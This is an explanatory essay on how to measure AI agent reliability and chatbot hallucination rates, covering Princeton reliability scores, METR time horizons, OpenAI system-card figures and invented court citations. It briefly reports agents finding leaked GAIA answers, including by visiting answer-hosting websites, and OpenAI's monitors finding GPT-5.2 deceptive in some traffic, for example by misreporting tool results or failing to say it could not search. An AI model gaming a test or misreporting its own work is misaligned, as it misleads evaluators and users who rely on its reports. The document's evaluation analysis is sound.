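**Safety.** Newer models broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, but ten of the 15 agents on the dashboard have a harm score of 0.50 or less, which means their violations averaged medium severity or worse.

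### Does reliability really lag behind accuracy?

The individual findings are more convincing than the headline comparison. Accuracy and the reliability score have different scales, so a larger rise in points doesn't show faster improvement. On the dashboard, the lowest-ranked agent has 16.7% accuracy and a reliability score of 0.69, and the highest-ranked has 74.6% and 0.87. Accuracy is 58 points higher and reliability only 18. The differences are much closer when measured against a perfect score, since the highest-ranked agent's shortfall is 70% smaller in accuracy and 58% smaller in reliability.

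The score's weighting also limits how far it can rise. Robustness, which was already high for the weakest agents, makes up a third of the score, while outcome consistency makes up only a ninth. If the erratic and steady agents were alike in everything else, their overall scores would differ by only 0.07, even though the erratic agent has a pass^5 of 0.33 and the steady agent 0.80. A company that cares mainly about repeated success should look at pass^k or outcome consistency directly.

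Rabanser and colleagues designed their reliability measures to be independent of accuracy, but across the 15 agents on the dashboard, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is about 0.92. Some of this correlation is built into the formulas, as the example of the agent that always states 90% shows. Agents with almost the same accuracy still differ on individual measures. Two agents with accuracies of 50.3% and 49.9% have outcome consistency scores of 0.55 and 0.67, and the less consistent one has the higher overall reliability.

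Rabanser and colleagues fixed their list of measures before running the experiments, so they couldn't choose those that best supported their conclusion. In their plain-language account, they also concede that reliability isn't necessarily improving slowly just because it is improving more slowly than accuracy. If the trend in their first set of results continued in a straight line, agents would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 90% to 99% is about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%.

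#### The corrected formula

An earlier version of the paper used a faulty formula for outcome consistency. For each task, it divided an estimate of the variance between runs by *p*(1 − *p*), the variance expected at success rate *p*, and subtracted the result from 1. The estimate included a standard correction for small samples, which made it 25% too large with five runs. Whenever the runs disagreed, the formula therefore gave 1 − 1.25, and the software replaced this negative number with zero, so a task with four successes in five runs scored the same as one with three.

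The new formula divides the variance, calculated without the small-sample correction, by 0.25, its maximum for any task. This gives 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), or (2*p* − 1)². In the original results, outcome consistency ranged from 0.30 to 0.75, so the agents looked less consistent than they do now, though the set of models also changed. Four readers had spotted the mistake. Princeton reports that the general trend still holds under the new formula.

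The new formula errs slightly in the other direction when there are few runs, giving scores that are too high, because an erratic agent will sometimes get the same result five times by luck. Its expected score from *K* runs is (2*p* − 1)² + 4*p*(1 − *p*)/*K*. The erratic agent in the example would average 0.49 over five runs instead of 0.36, and an agent that succeeded half the time on every task would average 0.20 instead of 0.

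#### Faulty answer keys and leaked answers

Errors in the answer key make an agent look less predictable than it is. If an agent confidently solves a task but the key is wrong, the evaluator records an overconfident failure. When Rabanser and colleagues compared all 50 airline tasks with the 26 verified ones, accuracy was much higher on the verified set, and predictability and safety were better for almost every agent. Consistency and robustness didn't reliably improve. A wrong key can mark five identical successes as failures, which leaves outcome consistency unchanged.

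The group also discovered that agents could find the GAIA answers. The answer was in a file the agent could open, file paths revealed the name of the test, and some agents went straight to websites that host the answers. Leaked answers can make an agent look both more accurate and more consistent. A separate bug made agents fail every task with an Excel file, and five failures in a row count as perfect consistency. The group fixed these problems before producing the published results, but the problems show how easily the test environment can affect a score meant to describe the agent.

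#### Two benchmarks, one scaffold and temperature zero

Two sets of tasks are a narrow basis for a conclusion about agents in general. With 26 airline tasks, each task is worth almost 4 percentage points, so small differences between models on τ-bench mean little. Each benchmark also used only one scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and feeds back the results. A different scaffold might retry more carefully or check the agent's work. The group plans to test Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, which people use in practice.

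Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, which probably overstates consistency for users whose software runs at a higher temperature. Reasoning models, which include many of the newer models, don't let users choose the temperature, so those ran at the provider's default. Part of the lack of progress in consistency could therefore come from comparing older models at zero with newer ones at a less favourable setting. Testing the older models at a higher temperature would show how much this matters.

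### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability follows from capability only at perfect accuracy, so it still needs separate measurement, although some people conclude otherwise. A model that always succeeds is consistent, and it can truthfully state 100% confidence every time. Current agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and evaluators keep writing harder tests as models improve. Two agents with the same imperfect accuracy can fail in quite different ways, and one that does well under test conditions can fail when the conditions change.

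How much room is left for such differences depends on the accuracy and on how often the agent repeats the task. For a given accuracy, outcome consistency and pass^k are lowest if the agent has the same chance of success on every task, and highest if it always succeeds on some and always fails on the rest. This gives the following limits:

| Accuracy | Lowest outcome consistency | Range of pass^5 | Range of pass^100 |
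|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.36 | 0.33–0.80 | 0.00–0.80 |
| 95% | 0.81 | 0.77–0.95 | 0.01–0.95 |
| 99% | 0.96 | 0.95–0.99 | 0.37–0.99 |
| 99.9% | 0.996 | 0.995–0.999 | 0.90–0.999 |

At 99% accuracy, someone who asks for the same thing five times hardly needs a separate measure of consistency. A business that handles the same request a hundred times a day still needs one, because its chance of getting through the day without an error could be anywhere from 37% to 99%. The objection therefore gets stronger as models improve, but accuracy has to be higher before it holds for heavy users than for occasional ones. It also doesn't cover safety, since an agent that fails only once in a thousand tasks can still delete the customer database in that one failure.

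More reliability isn't always better. A brainstorming assistant that produced the same ideas every time would be perfectly consistent but not very useful. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that users leave out any reliability measure that conflicts with what they want from the agent.

### What reliability engineers would add

In engineering, reliability usually means the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues don't claim to measure this. They argue that nobody can yet list an agent's operating conditions, because it can encounter almost any website or request, and that "failure" is ambiguous if an agent reaches the right result by breaking a rule. They offer their scores as a practical start while researchers work out better definitions.

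Pan and colleagues, who are reliability engineers, think a claim that a system is reliable should first specify what counts as a failure, which users and tools the claim covers, and what evidence supports it. They would count a correct answer with invalid reasoning as a failure, because the same reasoning could produce a wrong answer next time. They count it as a success if the system detects that it lacks support for a conclusion and abstains. They also add two dimensions: whether people can stop and reverse a failure, and whether people can audit and restrict what the system does.

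In their view, evidence is valid only for the exact configuration tested. If the shop changes the refund agent's instructions or switches to a newer model, it has to repeat the affected tests. This is stricter than current practice, and expensive when developers release new models every few months. But it follows from the Princeton results, where a change in wording considerably lowered some agents' accuracy.

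### Time horizons at 50% and 80% success

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports capability at more than one success rate. It measures a task's length by how long a human expert takes to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the task length at which it should succeed 80% of the time. Both horizons are measured in the human expert's time, and the model itself usually takes much less.

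The estimates come from more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with six runs of each. METR fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. In a technical note, METR (2026) gives the formula for the horizon at any success rate *p*:

horizon = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* is how steeply success falls with task length. For 80% success, the expression in brackets is 1/4, so the 50% horizon is 4^(1/*β*) times as long as the 80% horizon. The two horizons therefore grow at the same rate only if *β* is the same across models.

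METR describes the trends at 50% and 80% as very similar, but during 2025 the gap between the horizons widened. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's original figures for the first two models in this table:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 |

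From o3 to Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon tripled while the 80% horizon grew by about a third. Three models are too few to overturn a trend that goes back to 2019, and METR has since enlarged its set of tasks and corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. The mistake involved an extra penalty of a kind that usually flattens the curve, which would exaggerate the gap between the two horizons. Still, for these models, it would have been too optimistic to assume in 2025 that dependable performance was growing as fast as the 50% horizon.

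Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, offers a possible explanation. Using results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian found that difficulty for AI barely increases between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, then rises steadily again for longer tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The 80% horizons in the table are all near 30 minutes, where further progress becomes harder.

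#### Uncertain figures for the newest models

METR's test has too few hard tasks to measure current models' 50% horizons precisely. When METR (2026) introduced the current set of tasks in January 2026, it already noted that few of them were too hard for the latest models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its page and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. An 80% horizon is shorter, so more tasks of the relevant length are available to estimate it.

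The human times are uncertain as well. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons under different assumptions about these times. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10%. METR's figures are therefore better for judging the speed of progress than for deciding whether a model can handle a particular four-hour job.

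#### What an 80% horizon leaves out

An 80% horizon requires a higher success rate than a 50% one, but it doesn't measure consistency. The erratic and steady agents would have the same horizon, because METR's curve uses only the overall success rate at each task length. For GPT-5, METR also reports consistency across repeated runs. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. With six runs per task, that is a pass^6 of about one third and a pass@6 of about two thirds. Someone who could reliably check six attempts could get about twice as many of these tasks done as someone who needed every attempt to succeed.

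METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate. Extending the formula with GPT-5's original figures gives a 99% horizon of about half a minute. That number shouldn't be taken literally, because it relies on the curve far from most of the data, but it shows that a two-hour horizon at 50% is a poor guide to performance on work that has to be right nearly every time.

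METR's standard tasks also have success criteria that a computer can check, and developers can use the same kind of check to train models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities needed for AI research are becoming harder to measure. Their November update added longer tasks and some that depend on judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models continued to improve rapidly on the checkable tasks. But when asked to design new evaluations for METR's researchers, they produced none that the staff considered useful. They were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

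## How well do test scores predict errors in everyday use?

Test scores are a poor guide to how often a chatbot will be wrong in everyday use, and can be too optimistic or too pessimistic. In August 2025, OpenAI tested GPT-5-thinking with web search on three public sets of prompts that ask for long factual answers. *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart in the model's system card, shows that between 0.7% and 1.0% of its claims were wrong. For prompts from ChatGPT's own traffic, also with search, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives 4.5%, roughly four to six times as high. Hard closed-book tests, by contrast, overestimate everyday errors. GPT-5 answered about half of the AA-Omniscience questions wrong in 2025, but few people ask a chatbot questions as specialized as the test's question about the heating value of coal coke.

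OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* shows that with search off, GPT-5-thinking had error rates of 1.1%, 1.4% and 3.7% on the public prompt sets, all below its 4.5% on real prompts with search on. Search therefore doesn't explain the gap between public and real prompts, and the prompts themselves are a more likely cause. FActScore, the public set with the highest error rate, asks for biographies, and a model can find most of a biography on a page or two, while ChatGPT's users ask about much messier things.

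### How OpenAI grades answers to real prompts

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, describes how OpenAI measures factual errors on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. The model answers the prompts, and a second model that can search the web checks the answers for factual errors. OpenAI then reports the share of all claims that contain an error and the share of answers that contain at least one major error.

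These two rates count different kinds of error. Suppose a baker asks a chatbot about allergen labels, and it makes three claims: EU law lists 14 allergens, walnuts are covered, and the regulation dates from 2011. Getting the year wrong wouldn't affect her labels, but telling her that walnuts needn't be declared could put a customer in hospital. Either mistake makes one claim in three wrong, so both raise the claim-level rate equally. Only the mistake about walnuts should raise the answer-level rate, though the card doesn't define "major".

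The card gives its overall results in charts. Aigazine, a news site, reports them as follows:

| Model | Wrong claims | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), published the same day, roughly confirms the right-hand column. It reports that, with search on, 8.8% of GPT-5.1 Thinking's answers and 6.1% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's contained errors. The first figure matches Aigazine's exactly and the second is close, which suggests that the announcement counts only major errors. With search off, the rates were 12.7% and 12.0%, so search roughly halved GPT-5.2's rate, and without it GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-5.1.

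OpenAI reports in its announcement that answers with errors became 30% less common, but in the system card it describes GPT-5.2 Thinking as on par with its predecessors or slightly better. Both descriptions are defensible, because a fall from 8.8% to 6.1% is a 30% reduction but amounts to only 2.7 fewer answers with errors per 100.

Comparing these rates with the ones from August would be a mistake. In August, 4.5% of GPT-5-thinking's claims were wrong and 4.8% of its answers had a major error. In December, the share of wrong claims was down to 1.1%, but the share of answers with a major error was up to 7.3%. OpenAI notes that its comparison figures come from the latest version of each older model, but a model update is unlikely to have caused both changes. OpenAI more likely changed the prompts, the way it splits answers into claims, or the standard for a major error. A graph of the August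 and December claim rates would show a large improvement that may come mostly from a change of method.

### From wrong claims to wrong answers

If both of GPT-5.2 Thinking's rates counted the same kind of error, and errors struck claims independently, the two rates would reveal how many claims an answer contains. With a share *c* of claims wrong and *k* claims per answer, the share of answers with at least one error would be

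1 − (1 − *c*)^*k*

Setting this to 5.8% with *c* = 0.8% gives *k* ≈ 7.4, or about seven claims per answer. That estimate is unreliable because the 0.8% includes minor errors and the 5.8% doesn't. If only half of the wrong claims were major, *c* would be 0.4% and *k* would be about 15.

Independence is also doubtful. A model that picks the wrong tax year will get every threshold in the answer wrong, and one that confuses two people with the same name will get most of the biography wrong. Clustering of this kind lowers the share of bad answers for a given number of bad claims. Take 100 answers of 20 claims each, with 0.8% of the claims wrong, which makes 16 wrong claims in all:

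| How the 16 wrong claims fall | Answers with at least one error |
|---|---|
| Independently | about 15 |
| In pairs | 8 |
| In groups of four | 4 |

In the August data, o3 had far fewer bad answers than independent errors would produce, and so did GPT-5-thinking. Clustering can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5-thinking made about 7.5 claims per answer, so 100 answers contained about 34 wrong claims, but only about five of those answers had a major error. Packing 34 wrong claims into five answers would take seven per answer, or nearly every claim in them. So many of the wrong claims were probably minor. The same sum for the chart's other three models, o3, gpt-5-main and GPT-4o, comes to about five wrong claims for each answer with a major error. (All this assumes that OpenAI pooled the claims from all answers before calculating the percentage.)

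A very low error rate per claim can still mean a much higher error rate per answer. When OpenAI sorted the December prompts by subject, GPT-5.2 Thinking with browsing had a hallucination rate below 1% in five areas, including law and regulation, finance and tax, and current news. That rate is almost certainly per claim, because about 6% of the model's answers overall had a major error. At 1% per claim, an answer with 20 claims has up to an 18% chance of containing at least one error, major or minor.

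#### Mistakes by the grader

OpenAI concedes that the models it uses to detect errors may make errors themselves. When so few claims are wrong, even a low rate of false alarms makes a large difference. Suppose 0.5% of claims are wrong, and the grader catches 80% of those but also flags 0.4% of the correct claims. It would rightly flag 0.4% of all claims and wrongly flag about another 0.4%. The reported error rate would be about 0.8%, and about half of the flagged claims would be correct.

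A grader can also miss errors. Web access helps mainly with public facts, such as the date of a regulation. A grader can't use it to find out whether the baker and her landlord signed an amendment that nobody put in the file.

### The model that was tested and the model people use

An error rate measured on real prompts predicts errors in everyday use only if the same model answers under the same conditions. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 at maximum reasoning effort, but many users get a lower setting. It also ran the tests in a research environment, where output can differ slightly from ChatGPT's.

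ChatGPT may not use the model whose score the user has seen. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that, when GPT-5 came out, a fast model answered most questions, a slower reasoning model took the harder ones, and a router chose between them. Once users reached their limit, smaller versions took over. In the August chart, 11.6% of answers from gpt-5-main, the fast model, had a major error, compared with 4.8% for GPT-5-thinking. If the fast model had handled 80% of the prompts and each model had kept its rate, about 10% of answers would have had a major error, twice the better-known 4.8%. The real share depends on how many prompts the router sent to each model and how much harder the reasoning model's prompts were.

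A model's name can also mislead, because different versions can share it. In August 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT's paying users an updated GPT-5.6 Sol but kept the July version in Codex, its programming tool, and in ChatGPT Work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) distinguishes them by month. A user who looks up the error rate of "GPT-5.6 Sol" could easily find a figure for the version they aren't using.

### What the GPT-6 Astra figures measure

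The hallucinations section of OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra includes only the test on user-flagged conversations, with no error rate on representative prompts. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the October card for two related models, also shows only this kind of test under hallucinations.

OpenAI measures how often a model makes any error in these conversations, and how often it repeats the error a user had flagged. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both, especially at the lowest reasoning settings. This is useful evidence that Astra avoids known mistakes. It's less clear how much better Astra is in general, because choosing conversations in which older models failed can favour a new one. If two models each got 10% of questions wrong, with unrelated errors, they would be equally accurate. But on a test made up of the older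 model's mistakes, the older model would fail repeatedly while the newer one would get about 90% right. The comparison between Astra and Sol avoids this problem if the flagged mistakes all came from models older than Sol, but the card identifies them only as "prior models".

Users can also flag only the errors they notice. A fan will object if a chatbot gives the wrong date of birth for a famous singer, but a tenant may not notice a wrong notice period in a lease until the landlord objects, and by then won't think to report it. A test built from flagged conversations therefore probably has too few of the errors that people believe.

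#### The 4.2% figure

OpenAI's announcement of Astra included a hallucination rate of 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", against 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark seems to count misleading claims about the model's own abilities, such as an offer to phone a restaurant when it can't make calls, rather than false answers in general. OpenAI lists it under alignment, and the announcement describes an evaluation of "capability hallucination" in which Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent what it could do. That is close to the ratio between the two benchmark rates, which is 2.9.

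The figure also changed between archived copies of the announcement, which Forlini (2026) compared in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*. Astra's rate was 4.2% in the early copies on 3 September, then 2%, and 4.2% again by the next day. Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. In the middle version, Sol's rate was nearly five times Astra's, rather than about three times. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the version of the model, the surrounding software and the particular run. Noise of that size could account for most of a 4.2% rate, though it would hardly matter for a score near 80%.

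Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, complained to Forlini that the Astra system card doesn't always explain its evaluations properly. For the internal hallucination benchmark, they found "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items. Their complaint is justified, because the number of items affects whether a change in the rate is meaningful. With 100 items, a rate of 4.2% has a standard error of 2 points, so a drop from 4.2% to 2% could easily be luck. With 2,000 items, the standard error is under half a point, and the same drop would need another explanation. Both models' rates fell together, which suggests a change in the settings or the grading, but outsiders can't check. The card's section on flagged conversations also omits the number of conversations, a description of the grader, and whether the models could search.

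Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, was less surprised by the changes, because the model version and grading setup often shift in the last days before a launch. He would like companies to report what they changed whenever they revise a score.

#### False reports about the model's own work

Errors about the model's own abilities and actions matter in everyday use, though most people don't mean these by a "wrong answer". Someone who believes that a chatbot has searched the web will check its answer less carefully. In one of the Astra card's tests, OpenAI gave models a task that would normally need a search, but no working search tool, and recorded how often the final reply didn't mention that the model couldn't search. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol omitted this ten times as often as Astra.

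OpenAI used monitors to read GPT-5.2's written reasoning in real traffic, and found that the model was deceptive in 1.6% of cases. This broad category includes inventing facts or citations, misreporting what a tool returned, and showing more confidence in the answer than in the reasoning behind it.

The same card shows that an ordinary instruction can lead a model to make up an answer. OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about charts and checked whether models would answer anyway. GPT-5.2 Thinking did so more often than earlier models, partly because some prompts gave strict instructions such as "Only output an integer". A model that follows such an instruction can't explain that the chart is missing. Many businesses put similar instructions in their software so that the reply fits into a spreadsheet cell, and a test that allows "I don't know" as an answer won't predict how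 models behave there.

### Asking the same questions every day

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, published a benchmark in October 2026 for which it asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. People annotated 22 of the questions. The benchmark checks for outdated facts, missing regional caveats, and answers that change from one day to the next, which a single test with a fixed answer key tends to miss.

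A reply can mislead by omitting a regional caveat. Most working-age adults in England pay a charge for each NHS prescription, while prescriptions in Scotland and Wales are free. If someone in Glasgow asks what a prescription costs in the UK and the chatbot gives only the English charge, the reply would misinform them, but a grader whose answer key contains that charge would mark it correct. OpenAI's grader might not count this as an error either, since the figure is accurate for England.

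Daily repetition can catch an answer that was right in the first week and wrong in the tenth. A changed answer isn't always an error, though. If the government raises the charge in week five, the answer should change. If the charge stays the same and the chatbot gives two different figures, at least one is wrong, and a user who asked only once wouldn't see the discrepancy. The same consistency problem appears in tests of agents, but here both the facts and the chatbot's software can change between runs.

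Human annotation avoids having one model grade another, but it limits the number of questions. Ten weeks of daily answers to 22 questions comes to 1,540 replies per chatbot, but, as with Roig's repeated probes, the precision depends mostly on the number of distinct questions. If a chatbot got 2 of the 22 wrong, its error rate would be 9% with a standard error of about 6 points, however many days the test ran.

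### Legal work that fails on a single invention

An average rate of wrong claims is less useful to lawyers, because one invented precedent can ruin an otherwise excellent document. Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, a benchmark of legal work, gives no credit to any piece of work that contains a material hallucination. MLCR-AA, the test on medical records, has a similar rule.

Such a rule can reverse a ranking. In this invented example, each model's errors are unrelated to the quality of the rest of its work:

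| | Average credit without the rule | Work with a material hallucination | Average credit with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 85% | 20% | 68% |
| Model B | 75% | 5% | 71% |

Model A writes better memos, but a firm that has to discard every memo containing a fabrication would get more use from Model B. If the firm checks every citation and can fix an invented one in ten minutes, it might be better off with Model A. Rejecting every memo that contains a fabrication is right for work that goes out unchecked but rather harsh for a first draft.

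A buyer can't work out the hallucination rate from a score with the rule built in. Model B's 71% could equally come from a model that never invents anything but produces mediocre work. To tell whether hallucinations lowered the score, a buyer would need the score without the rule or the share of work that the rule disqualified. The result also depends heavily on how "material" is interpreted. A made-up judgment clearly qualifies and a wrong page number probably doesn't, but a real case cited for something it only half supports could be judged either way.

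### Why rare errors are hard to rule out

As models improve, it takes more testing to show how good they are. Suppose a model answers *n* independent questions without an error. If its true error rate were *p*, the chance of this would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* for small rates, the bound is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

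A hundred clean answers therefore rule out only error rates above about 3%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 clean answers, and more if any errors turn up:

| To show an error rate below | No errors found | One error found | Two errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 answers | 470 | 630 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 answers | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 answers | 47,000 | 63,000 |

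An accuracy of 99.999%, the top of the range that Rabanser and colleagues gave for unattended, high-stakes work, would take 300,000 clean answers.

A good model can also fail this test by bad luck. If its true error rate is 0.05%, half the permitted 0.1%, it has only a 22% chance of giving 3,000 answers in a row without an error. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would have to make about one error in 28,000 answers, a rate almost 30 times lower than the 0.1% the developer wants to certify.

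The calculation also assumes that the checker catches every error. If it misses half of them, 3,000 answers with no detected errors show only that the rate is below 0.2%. The answers must also be independent, so repeating the same questions doesn't make the test larger. If one of Full Fact's chatbots had answered all 22 questions correctly on all 70 days, the bound for new questions should be based on the 22 questions, not the 1,540 replies. The chatbot's error rate on new questions could still be as high as 13%.

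The hardest requirement is that the test questions resemble the ones the model will get. Three thousand correct answers about English leases don't establish the model's error rate on Scottish ones. The baker could test her order-reading model on her own emails, which are representative, but at twenty orders a day she would need 150 days to collect 3,000. By then the supplier may well have replaced the model, and on the strict view that Pan and colleagues take, she would have to repeat the affected tests. Large companies can collect 3,000 real prompts in minutes, but have difficulty checking the answers accurately enough to establish an error rate of 0.1%.

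Even a low error rate is worth measuring, because a widely used service can still make many errors. At an error rate of 0.1%, a service that gives a million answers a day gives a thousand wrong answers daily.

### Invented citations in court filings

Court records are among the best public evidence of hallucinations that caused trouble outside a test. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Many similar cases have followed. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found that someone had relied on invented material, typically a false citation.

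Each court case involving an invented citation is far better documented than a benchmark question. A judge has looked for the cited decision and found that it doesn't exist, and the ruling often describes how the mistake happened. These cases prove that invented citations get past people with a professional duty to check them. They also show the consequences, which no benchmark can do.

Nobody can calculate an error rate from the records, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with a chatbot. The records also don't show whether the rate is rising or falling. Suppose courts identified 100 filings with AI-invented citations one year and 300 the next, while the number of filings written with AI quadrupled. The count would have tripled, but the rate would have fallen by a quarter. If opposing lawyers had also begun to run every citation through a checking tool, they would have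 caught a larger share of the invented ones, and the true rate would have fallen by more than a quarter.

The count also leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed and those that a lawyer caught before filing, though both are errors by the model. It probably includes too few subtly wrong summaries of real cases, because finding those requires reading the judgment. An invented citation is easier to expose, since anyone with access to a legal database can look for the case.

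A random sample of filings would provide the missing denominator. If a court checked every citation in 3,000 randomly chosen filings and found none invented, the share of all filings with invented citations would be below about 0.1%. To get the rate for filings written with AI, the court would also have to know which filings those were, and lawyers with something to hide would be the least likely to disclose that they had used it.
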